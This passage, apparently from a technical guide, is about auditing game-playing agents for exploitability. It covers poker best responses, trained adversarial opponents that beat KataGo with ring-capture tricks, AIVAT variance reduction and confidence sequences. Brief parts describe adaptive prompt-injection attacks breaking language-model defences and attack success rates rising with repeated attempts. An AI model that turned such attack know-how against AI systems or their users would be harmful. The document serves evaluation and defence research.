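Without the bluffs, the equilibrium opponent wins an average of 1/3 of a chip more against a jack when it holds the queen and 1/3 of a chip less when it holds the king, so the two changes cancel. It still calls with the queen one time in three, although those calls now always lose. A best-responding opponent stops making them and doubles its winnings, from about 56 chips per thousand hands to about 111.

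Both versions of the agent would have the same average score against an equilibrium program, however many hands they played, even though an auditor might well choose such a program as the toughest available test. The auditor would find the flaw only by counting how often the agent bets the jack or by calculating the best response.

### Exploitability and NashConv

A player in the first seat can guarantee a value of −1/18. The agent without the bluffs earns −1/9 against a best response, so its exploitability in that seat is 1/18.

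Most agents have to play both seats. A measure called NashConv adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

NashConv(σ) = [*u*₁(BR(σ₂), σ₂) − *u*₁(σ)] + [*u*₂(σ₁, BR(σ₁)) − *u*₂(σ)]

Here σ is the pair of strategies σ₁ and σ₂, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' average payoffs. In a zero-sum game, *u*₁(σ) and *u*₂(σ) sum to zero, as do the two guaranteed values, so NashConv is the sum of the exploitabilities in the two seats. If the agent never bluffs in the first seat and plays its equilibrium strategy in the second, NashConv is 1/18 + 0 = 1/18.

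Papers define exploitability differently. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum by two, which gives the average winnings of a best-responding opponent who takes each seat half the time. For the Kuhn agent, that is 1/36. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses the term for the undivided sum. Anyone comparing published figures should first check for this factor of two.

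### Which games allow an exact answer

For years, most exact results came from games like Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game with 288 distinguishable situations by the count in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026). Even there, the calculation finds weaknesses that are hard to spot by eye. The paper built opponents by shifting equilibrium probabilities at every decision, without adding any single blunder, and a best response still earned between 0.20 and 1.84 chips a hand against them.

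Rudolph and colleagues released exact calculations for five much larger games: a version of liar's dice, two versions of tic-tac-toe, and two of Hex on a small board. In the tic-tac-toe and Hex games, players can't see each other's moves. The largest game has 29 billion states and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish. A calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware, because the program works from each player's own sequences of moves and never stores the full game tree.

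The method can handle larger games if their structure is convenient. Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points, and researchers could measure exploitability in it by 2011. No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of chips, and the version used in the annual computer poker competition has more than 10^160 decision points. Nobody can calculate a best response for that whole game, but it is possible for parts of it. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports exploitability for endgames that start at the last betting round. Those figures don't cover mistakes the agent made in earlier rounds.

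### The poker programs of 2016

Before 2016, programmers of no-limit poker agents could test them only by playing them against each other. The best programs solved a simplified game in advance, then looked up their moves in the solution. The simplified game treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other in their matches, which made them look close to perfect.

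Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a method they called local best response. It does the weighting step exactly and replaces the working back with a guess. The method keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the program might hold. After each of the program's moves, it multiplies every probability by the chance that the program would make that move with that hand. It then picks its own action on the assumption that, once the program has replied, nobody bets again. If there is no earlier bet to match, the value of betting *a* into a pot of *P* is

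*fP* + (1 − *f*)[*w*(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*)*a*]

where *f* is the chance that the program folds and *w* is the chance of beating the hands that don't fold.

Local best response follows the rules of poker, so on average it can't win more than the true best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and the bound can be loose. Against a program that always calls, the best plan is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if ahead, which wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as it is ahead and wins 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait through the first two betting rounds, it won 49.

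They tested two programs from earlier years and the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. With 97.5 percent confidence, each of the four could lose more than 3.18 big blinds a hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. Most of the loss came from treating similar hands as identical. The third-placed program of 2016 was the least exploitable of the four by this measure, although it had lost to the second-placed program in direct play.

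A fifth program distinguished every hand but was designed around only a few bet sizes. Limited to those sizes, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, even though a full best response under the same limit would have won 0.09. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.40. Local best response can therefore prove that an agent has a weakness, but its failure to win is only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

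Those programs have since been superseded. DeepStack and Libratus, two poker systems published in 2017 and 2018, refined their strategies during play for the situation they had reached. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks that play no-limit hold'em without grouping hands or searching ahead. Kubíček and colleagues trained one for four days, and it statistically drew with an up-to-date version of Slumbot, the second-placed program of 2016, over 900,000 hands. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports a positive win rate against Slumbot, also without search. Both results are against a single opponent and, as in Kuhn poker, such results can hide a large weakness.

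### Agents that compute during play

An agent that works out its strategy afresh at each decision has no stored table to use in the calculation. An auditor can build one by putting the agent into every situation and recording its probabilities. This works if the probabilities depend only on the situation. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant of matching pennies to show how the method can fail otherwise.

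In their game, the opponent secretly picks heads or tails. A public coin toss then puts the agent in situation A or situation B, and the agent picks heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 if the picks match and loses 1 if they differ. Because the opponent chooses before the toss, the agent is safe whenever its chances of playing heads in A and B average one half. Tossing a fair coin in both situations is safe, and so is always playing heads in A and tails in B.

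If the agent solves the game separately in each situation, it may use the second solution in A and the first in B. It then plays heads 75 percent of the time, and an opponent who always plays heads earns 0.5 a game. Šustr and colleagues found this failure in a published search algorithm, Online Outcome Sampling. Each of its separate solutions had an exploitability of about 0.001, but the strategy assembled from them had an exploitability of 0.17, even after a million rounds of computation. In this case, the problem can be seen in the assembled table.

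The table can be misleading if the agent has a memory. In the paper's example, an agent plays heads in whichever situation it meets first and tails in the other, then repeats those choices forever. An auditor who queries situations A and B, in either order, gets a table that looks perfectly safe. Yet the agent always plays heads in its first game, so an opponent who knows this is certain to win that game. A correct calculation has to cover a series of games and everything the agent might remember from them, and its size grows exponentially with the number of games.

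Developers can avoid this by clearing the agent's memory after each game. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm did so in a second paper, *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), partly because what their network learned in one situation was worsening its play in others. In three small games, they ran the extra computation at every decision and merged the results into one strategy, whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The computation made weak starting strategies much less exploitable, but in two of the games it made the strongest ones slightly more exploitable.

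DeepStack and Libratus used a method of recomputing a two-player zero-sum strategy that provably never makes it more exploitable. The method lets the opponent choose to take what the stored strategy would have given it, so the new strategy has to do at least as well against every opponent. The guarantee assumes that the computation finishes, which it may not do if the agent has to answer within two seconds. The auditor should therefore build the table under the time limit the agent will have after release.

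How an agent turns its probabilities into a move also affects how much an opponent can gain. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a search-based agent for competitive Pokémon battles and tests it with a form of local best response, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. The opponent gained 0.0004 per decision when the agent drew its move at random from its calculated probabilities, and 0.117 when the agent always submitted the most probable move. Both figures come from the agent's own simplified model of the battle, so they leave out any weakness in the moves it never considered. An audit that draws moves at random therefore doesn't measure the worst case for an agent that always submits its most probable move once deployed.

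### Three or more players

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that exploitability traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games. With more players, researchers run the same backward calculation once for each player, holding the others' strategies fixed, to see how much that player could gain by changing strategy. NashConv adds these gains, Fan and Farina average them, and Li and Huang take the largest in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026). Li and Huang also timed exact calculations for Kuhn poker with one more card than there are players. The calculation took a few thousandths of a second for three players and about half a minute for six.

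None of these numbers measures what the agent's owner most wants to know. With three players, one opponent's gain may come entirely at the other opponent's expense. The calculation also doesn't cover cases where opponents change strategy together.

The auditor can calculate a lower bound on the agent's average payoff by treating all the other players as one opponent who sees all their cards and tries only to minimize that payoff. The backward calculation works again for this single opponent, and the bound holds whether or not the real opponents coordinate. The bound may be far too pessimistic for opponents who can't see each other's cards. The backward calculation doesn't work for them, because each one's best action depends on what the others do in situations it can't tell apart.

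Recomputing during play also loses its general guarantee. Li and Huang found that the standard method raised the largest gain by more than 0.02 antes in 29 percent of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 2 percent in three-player Leduc hold'em. They proved a limit on how much a given update can raise this gain, and the agent can calculate that limit before using the update. If the limit is above a chosen tolerance, the agent keeps its stored strategy. This check stopped every harmful update in their tests, but it also rejected many harmless ones. With six players, the check took 27 seconds and the update itself took 170 minutes.

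### Language-model agents

A language-model agent rarely comes with a table of probabilities for its moves, and experimenters usually just ask it for a move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), for example, prompts the model for only a single action in a three-player game related to Kuhn poker. If the model reasons first, its probability of betting is an average over all the lines of reasoning it might produce, and there are too many of these to list.

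The situations are also hard to list. For a language model, a situation is the entire text it receives, and it may play the same cards differently if they are described in different words. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents on Kuhn poker with a prompt that includes their reflections on earlier games, so even this tiny game has an enormous number of situations for them. In a negotiation, the opponent writes part of the text, so no complete list is possible.

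Evaluators therefore tend to rely on scores instead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested its own trained program for liar's poker, a bluffing game, by training opponents against it, but evaluated OpenAI's o3 model by having it play the program. The program won 55 percent of 1,000 hands.

Sampling can recover the table when the game is small, the prompt has a fixed wording and the agent starts each hand with no memory. Black-box access is enough, because the auditor writes the prompt and can deal the agent any card. The first player in Kuhn poker faces only six situations, since it can hold any of three cards either at the opening or after it checks and the opponent bets. A thousand fresh runs in each situation would measure a bluffing rate of one in three to within about three percentage points. If *b* is the true rate and the rest of the strategy is the equilibrium one, exploitability is (1/3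 − *b*)/6 for an agent that bluffs too little and (*b* − 1/3)/3 for one that bluffs too much. An error of three points shifts the calculated exploitability by at most 0.01 chips a hand, compared with an exploitability of 0.056 for an agent that never bluffs.

The estimate is biased towards overstating the agent's worst-case loss, because a best response to the sampled table also exploits sampling errors. An agent with a perfect strategy would seem to lose about 0.003 chips a hand from errors in its estimated bluffing rate alone. Foster's method avoids this bias by choosing the response with half the samples and scoring it on the other half.

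The number of runs needed rises quickly with the size of the game. At a thousand runs per situation, Leduc hold'em would take 288,000 runs, which is affordable with a cheap model. The largest game that Rudolph and colleagues can solve exactly would take 27 billion.

Local best response needs probabilities only for the situations that come up in play. Lisý and Bowling showed that these can be estimated by sampling the agent's moves, and that the method's winnings are still a valid lower bound on the agent's worst-case loss if the move the agent actually plays comes from a fresh sample. With ten samples per decision, the method won 1.98 big blinds a hand from the program that knew only a few bet sizes. But it has to sample the agent's move for every hand the agent might hold. In Texas hold'em, ten samples for each hand means about 13,000 runs of a language model for a single decision, and another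 13,000 for each bet size the method considers. For most language-model agents, auditors have to look for a good attack, usually by training an opponent, instead of calculating the best one.

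## Searching for the worst case with trained opponents

The board game Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so no computer can work back through them all to find the best reply to an agent. An auditor can still train an opponent by trial and error:

1. Freeze the agent so that it stops learning.
2. Let a learning program play many thousands of games against it, with no aim except to beat this one agent.
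3. Count how often the trained opponent wins in fresh games, and record what it cost to train.

Researchers call the trained opponent an adversarial policy. Its winnings put a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, as those of local best response do in poker. Unlike local best response, which relies on a rule of thumb about betting, the trained opponent learns its strategy through play.

Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, used this procedure on two games too large for an exact calculation. For each frozen agent, they trained ten opponents per seat on the same budget, scored each over 100,000 games and kept the best result. In Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, agents trained with their new method did no better in direct matches than agents trained with an older one. But the trained opponents gained only about half as much against the new method's agents, 0.17 instead of 0.36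 (summed over the two seats). As with the poker programs of 2016, the agents differed in exploitability in a way that direct matches did not show.

### Setting up the search

The best-documented searches were run against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then improves on the network's first guess by exploring possible continuations, each of which counts as one search step.

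The attackers had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The opponents they trained used this access to plan ahead, running the network to predict KataGo's replies. An auditor should give test opponents at least as much access as real opponents might get, because secret details can leak after release.

An opponent that loses every game learns little about which moves help, so the attackers began with weak versions of the agent and raised the difficulty whenever the opponent was winning often enough. Training stalls if the difficulty rises too sharply. In one run, an opponent that had moved straight to an agent using 64 search steps won 3 percent of its games and was not improving. Restarting against the same agent with 4 search steps worked much better. The auditor can also start from an opponent that someone trained earlier,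 which saves time but may lead back to the weakness that opponent already exploited. In one experiment, an opponent that started as a copy of the agent made no progress in 50 million training steps.

The auditor also has to fix the training budget and the agent's computation per move. Testing an agent with little search takes less computation, but the opponent may learn a trick that fails against the agent at full strength. The agent's other settings should match those it will have after release. In the Go research, some opponents won far more often in training than in the final tests, partly because KataGo's settings were different in training.

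Someone should also watch the games. One opponent learned to drag out play until the move limit, at which point the program scored the unfinished board as if it were final. At one stage, 59 percent of its games ended this way. The researchers stopped this by counting such games as worse than a normal loss.

### The 2022 attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to beat the strongest KataGo network of 2022. Training the first opponent took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points.

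The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The first opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they trained a second opponent against the patched program, it developed a completely different plan. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program using 4,096 steps of search a move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. At ten million steps, which take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the second opponent still won 72 percent of 50 games. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute by the estimate at the time and 10 percent by a later one.

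This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent loses to amateurs, so its wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 percent of games without a computer's help. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness.

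### Three defences, tested in 2024

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions that arise during the attack. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 steps. After the opponent trained for another 1,155 GPU-days, however, it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a longer run of this defence and two others. Against KataGo's December 2023 network, they trained one opponent starting from an early, half-trained version of the 2022 opponent. It found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because Go forbids repeating a position. This opponent won 91 percent of games at 512 steps, and training it took 6 percent of the compute used to train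 KataGo. Another opponent, which started from the ring attack and was trained further, won 65 percent of games at 4,096 steps and 27 percent at 65,536.

KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring opponent's win rate at 4,096 steps fell from 65 to 3 percent, and the two-stone opponent won none of 200 games at 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent. Using a larger, more oblong ring, it won 75 percent of games at 4,096 steps and 56 percent at 65,536. Training it took 9 percent as much compute as training KataGo, but most of that went into the earlier opponents it was built on. The last stage took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7 percent of KataGo's training compute.

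For the second defence, the researchers alternated over nine rounds between training an agent against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the improved agent. The final agent won about 97 percent of its training games against its last training opponent. A new opponent that had never played the agents from earlier rounds then won 81 percent of its games against the final agent at 512 steps, using under 5 percent as much training compute as the agent. When the researchers instead gave the existing line of opponents one more round of training, the resulting opponent won 59 percent at 4,096 steps and 42 percent at 65,536. Including all earlier rounds, training that opponent used 26 percent as much compute as training the agent.

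The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information about the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network assesses whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans at 32,768 steps. The original opponent won only 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 steps, but a new opponent won 78 percent at 65,536 steps, again by capturing a ring.

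| Defended agent | Known opponent wins | New opponent wins at 4,096 steps | New opponent wins at 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 steps) | 75% | 56% |
| Agent after nine rounds | about 3% (300 steps) | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 steps) | – | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the opponent that had won 81 percent of games won only 4 percent once the agent used 4,096 steps. But the first two defences seem to have taught the agents to recognise particular rings instead of the general danger. Rings differ in size and in the stones inside them, and a human who can stop one variant can stop nearly all of them. The networks did not generalise as well, so a new opponent only had to find a variant missing from the training games.

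The transformer had no training against rings. It probably resisted the original opponent mainly because that opponent had learned to exploit a different network. Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play, in which an agent trains only against itself, is the cause. An agent that never attacks rings gets no practice defending them. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

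### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses opponents or positions chosen before the developer finished the agent. In an adaptive test, the opponent trains against the finished agent. The weakness in the May 2024 KataGo looked almost gone on the fixed test, where its loss rates were 3 percent and zero, but its loss rate on the adaptive test was 75 percent.

A fixed test set loses value when the developer trains on it, because a good score may then mean only that the agent has learned those cases. Keeping the set secret helps, but it still contains only the attacks its makers thought of. Old opponents remain useful for checking, with little effort, whether an update has brought back a known weakness. To support a claim about opponents who can adapt, the auditor has to train new opponents after the last change to the agent, and again after any fix.

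The same reversal happened with language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences. Most had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks, but attackers who adapted to the defence broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

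Fixed tests are still common. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that mixing transformer layers into a Go network cut the original ring opponent's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. Every game started from one of 24 positions that already contained a ring, and the researchers trained no new opponent. The drop is good evidence that the network handles those positions better. The vision transformer had done even better against the same opponent before it lost 78 percent of its games to a new one, although the two tests used different starting positions.

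KataGo now has transformer networks, which are significantly stronger than its earlier ones at almost the same speed, according to *Transformers are here* by the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Nobody appears to have published a search for their weaknesses using newly trained opponents.

The most prominent recent win against KataGo came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap after studying it for months (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Many experts had thought even one win would be a success. Shin won the last game through calm territorial play and observed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. The match shows how well a determined human can prepare for a particular agent, but it isn't evidence of a weakness like the ring, because the handicap gave Shin a large advantage.

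Trained opponents do just as well in some faster games as they do in Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search against agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. Opponents trained until they stopped improving won between 91 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the side they played and how the agent had been trained. Even an agent from league training, which uses a varied group of opponents, lost 94 percent of the time.

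### Reporting success against budget

A single win rate is hard to interpret unless auditors also know how much training the opponent needed to achieve it. They can plot the opponent's win rate against its training budget, with a separate curve for each amount of search the agent may use. The agent from the nine-round arms race shows why auditors need to consider both training and search.

| Where the opponent started | GPU-days | Share of agent's training compute | Wins at 512 steps | Wins at 4,096 steps | Wins at 65,536 steps |
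|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of the 2022 opponent | 1,401 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Finished 2022 opponent | 2,434 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Opponent from the previous round | 7,337 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |

A firm that runs this agent at 512 steps should expect an opponent trained with fairly little compute to beat it most of the time. At 4,096 steps, the two opponents trained with less compute almost always lose, and the least compute known to produce a reliable attack is about three times as high.

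Each successful opponent sets an upper limit on the computation needed to train one that beats the agent, since someone else may find a way that needs less. Tseng and colleagues point out that, at equal computation per move, winning half the games takes at most as much training computation as the agent itself did, because a copy of the agent would win half. An attack is therefore most informative when it takes far less computation than training the agent did or wins far more than half the games.

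The auditor should report the compute used to train an opponent in absolute units as well as percentages. The opponent that beat the vision transformer used 467 percent of its target's training compute, but the target had received only 563 GPU-days of training, so the percentage makes the defence look stronger than it was. The auditor should also state how much of the compute went into earlier opponents. An attacker who could download the previous ring opponent would have needed 293 GPU-days to beat the May 2024 KataGo, while one starting from nothing would have needed about 3,700 by the same route.

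Choosing the best of several opponents can exaggerate its success, as with a best response to sampled moves, so the chosen opponent should play new games to measure its win rate again. If ten opponents would each win half their games in the long run and each plays 50, the best of the ten will appear to win about 61 percent on average. With 100,000 games per opponent, as in Holeček and Lisý's study, the error is negligible.

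For language-model agents, the attacker's budget may be a number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures showing that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would have been 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with a hundred. Some cases are evidently much harder than others, so an auditor can't calculate the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one.

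### When the search finds nothing

If a trained opponent loses all 200 of its test games, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that this opponent would win fewer than 1.5 percent of games in the long run, but other opponents may do better. An auditor who stopped testing the nine-round agent after the opponent trained with 2,434 GPU-days of compute would have seen that opponent win 5 percent of games at 4,096 steps, although another opponent could win 59 percent.

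A search for weaknesses can fail because it gets stuck. In rounds five, six and eight of the arms race, the new opponents did badly against the agents they were trained to beat, so those three agents looked unusually robust. The opponent from round nine later beat all three, even when those agents used a lot of search. Slow progress is also not a reliable sign that there is nothing to find. The 2022 opponent improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a plan that worked against KataGo with search.

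A fall in the trained opponents' score can be ambiguous. *Beyond Reasoning* reports that opponents trained against an early version of its liar's poker program earned about 1.0 units a round, while those trained against later versions earned about 0.25. The later versions are probably sounder, but some of the drop could come from weaknesses that the same training method can no longer find.

Several searches give stronger evidence than one long one if they are likely to fail for different reasons. If each independent search has a probability *s* of finding a weakness that exists, the chance that *k* searches all miss it is (1 − *s*)^*k*. With five searches, this chance is about 0.4 percent if *s* = 2/3 and 59 percent if *s* = 0.1. But five runs from the same starting point may all get stuck in the same place, in which case they give little more evidence than one run.

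The Go results suggest training opponents from a mix of early and late starting points. The half-trained version of the 2022 opponent led to the previously unknown two-stone trick, but both opponents that started there lost their strength against an agent with more search. The opponents that kept winning at 65,536 steps had all started from finished ring opponents. An auditor who used only one kind of start would have missed either the new weakness or the attacks that still work against more search. The learning method and how quickly the difficulty rises are also worth varying.

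The auditor can estimate *s* by running the same search on agents with planted weaknesses, ideally in a small game where an exact best response shows the most an opponent can gain. A method that misses planted weaknesses half the time in the small game will probably miss more in a larger one.

Narisetty and colleagues report a failed search with appropriate caution. They tested a defence that checks a language-model agent's actions with fixed rules outside the model. The defence cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. They describe this as a small result from a weak model and one kind of attack, and note that a stronger attack has not been tried. A similar statement about a Go agent might be: "We trained six opponents from three starting points, each for 1,000 GPU-days and with access to the network's outputs. None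 won more than 4 percent of 1,000 games at 4,096 search steps."

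## Measuring play: how many games and against whom

A trained opponent shows how badly an agent can do against someone who prepares for it. The owner also wants to know how the agent usually does, which the auditor can estimate by letting it play and averaging the results. The auditor must choose how many games to run and which opponents to use. More games reduce the effect of luck, but they can't make up for a badly chosen set of opponents.

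### How luck hides skill

In poker, good decisions often lose. A player can bet everything with the better hand and lose 100 big blinds because the last card helps the opponent. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds a hand in no-limit Texas hold'em, so single results typically land about that far from the average. Differences in skill are much smaller, and professionals consider an edge of 0.09 big blinds a hand huge.

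If the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* independent hands has a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±1.96 × *s*/√*n*. If *s* is 10 big blinds, an auditor who wants to know the agent's average to within 0.1 big blinds needs (1.96 × 10 / 0.1)² hands, or about 38,400. Halving the margin to 0.05 takes four times as many, about 154,000.

Matches against people can easily be too short to show who is better. The poker program Claudico lost to four professionals by just over 0.09 big blinds a hand over 80,000 hands, and this result was only on the edge of statistical significance. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds a hand, the margin of error for a match of that length is also 0.09.

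Longer matches are expensive. Testing Libratus took four professionals 20 days, from morning to evening, for a prize pool of $200,000 (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT Family of Techniques*). Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds a hand over 120,000 hands, which was significant at the 99.98 percent level (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026, *AV-AIVAT*). Testing language models requires no prize money, but running them in one poker framework costs between $0.07 and $0.30 a hand, so 38,400 hands would cost about $2,700 to $11,500.

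A simple way to reduce luck is to play every deal twice, with the players swapping seats and cards, so that good cards help both sides. The two versions of a deal can still go differently once someone makes a different bet. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this method with ten language models on Kaggle's public platform for AI competitions. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 900,000 hands.

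### Taking luck out of the results

Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT (short for "action-informed value assessment tool"), removes more luck by replacing the effect of a known random choice with its average. Kuhn poker is small enough to show how. Take the equilibrium agent in the first seat, which loses an average of 1/18 of a chip a hand against an equilibrium opponent. Suppose it gets the jack and bluffs, and an opponent with the queen calls. The agent loses 2 chips, and AIVAT adjusts this result as follows:

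1. Average over the cards the agent might have held. The opponent saw only a bet and would have been just as likely to call if the agent had held the king. When this agent bets against a queen, it has the king three times in four. It wins 2 with the king and loses 2 with the jack, so the −2 becomes ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = +1.
2. Correct for the agent's own random choice. Against a queen, the agent's bets are worth +1 on average and its checks −1. It bets two times in three, so before it chose, its average was ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = +⅓. Betting came out ⅔ above that, so subtract ⅔.
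3. Correct for the opponent's card. The agent averages +⅓ when the opponent has a queen and −1/18 over all three cards, so subtract the difference of 7/18.

The corrected result for this single hand is 1 − 2/3 − 7/18 = −1/18, which is exactly the agent's long-run average. The two match because the values are exact and the opponent made no mistake. If an opponent with the king had folded to the same bluff, the corrected result would have been about +2.94, which is 3 chips higher, because folding the king there gives away 3 chips and AIVAT does not remove the effects of the opponent's decisions.

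Each correction for a random choice has the form

(sum over actions *a* of *p*(*a*) × *v*(*a*)) − *v*(the action that occurred)

where *p*(*a*) is the true probability of the action and *v*(*a*) is the evaluator's estimate of what it is worth. Over many hands, the last term averages out to the sum before it, so the correction averages zero. This holds even if the estimates are badly wrong. Bad estimates leave more noise in the results, but they don't favour either player.

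The argument relies on the evaluator knowing the probabilities and fixing the estimates before seeing the hand. An evaluator who adjusts the estimates afterwards can make a difference look significant when it isn't. Li and colleagues cite Kim and Sandholm's paper for this risk. The evaluator may still improve the estimates during the evaluation, as long as each hand affects only the corrections of later hands.

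In Burch and colleagues' tests on no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds to 4, so a tenth as many hands gave the same precision. Correcting only for the luck of the cards cut the standard deviation by 18 percent. In Leduc hold'em, with both players at equilibrium, AIVAT removed 99.8 percent of the standard deviation, even though it used only one player's probabilities. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, the estimates fitted less well, and AIVAT removed between 48 and 75 percent.

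Language-model agents rarely reveal the probabilities behind their actions, but AIVAT can use the opponent's probabilities instead, though this leaves some of the noise from the agent's own random choices. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) builds AIVAT into a public test in which every agent plays the same near-equilibrium poker program.

Li and colleagues analysed 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents, using AIVAT corrections supplied by the platform. The corrections cut the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a median factor of 54. Because the number of hands needed is proportional to the variance, the same cut would reduce the 38,400 hands in the earlier example to about 710.

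### Stopping when the result is clear

The organisers of the Libratus match fixed the number of hands in advance, so play would have continued even if the result had been clear after a week. An evaluator who checks the interval after every hand and stops once it excludes zero is more likely to be misled than one who checks only at the end, because a 95 percent interval has a 5 percent chance of being wrong at each check.

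Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries whose true average was zero. The evaluator checked an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th and stopped the first time it excluded zero. This produced a false finding for 61 percent of the entries, half of them within 59 hands.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after every hand, and with 95 percent probability all these intervals contain the true average. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, without weakening the guarantee.

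Betting shows how this can work. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the agent's true average is zero, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, the gambler doesn't get richer on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach 20 units, the evaluator can reject zero with 95 percent confidence, however many games that took. Testing every other possible average in the same way leaves a range of averages that the evaluator hasn't rejected.

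An interval that lets the evaluator stop at any time requires more hands than an ordinary one. By the asymptotic formula that Li and colleagues use, reaching ±0.1 takes about 92,000 uncorrected hands if the interval is tuned for that number of hands, compared with 38,400 for an ordinary interval. Cutting the variance 54-fold reduces these figures to about 1,700 and 710. An evaluator who only needs to know which agent is better can often stop much sooner.

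How many fewer hands AIVAT requires depends on the kind of confidence sequence. With an asymptotic sequence, whose width follows the variation in the results, Li and colleagues needed a median of 74 times fewer hands to estimate an agent's average to within 1 big blind. With a bounded sequence, which is exact for any number of hands, they needed only 1.37 times fewer.

The bounded kind assumes a limit on how much one hand can change the result. In these matches a player could lose up to 200 big blinds on a hand, so the gambler has to keep each bet small. The money therefore grows slowly even if the results hardly vary. After *t* hands, the interval can't be narrower than ±4*B* ln(2/α)/*t*, where *B* is the limit and α is the allowed error rate of 0.05. With *B* = 200, reaching ±1 takes at least 2,950 hands and reaching ±0.1 takes at least 29,500, however well AIVAT works.

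Even the 1.37 has no exact guarantee, because the limit of 200 applies to the chips won or lost, and the AIVAT corrections can push a result past it. Li and colleagues proved a limit for corrected results only in Leduc hold'em, where it is 117 chips, compared with 13 for raw results.

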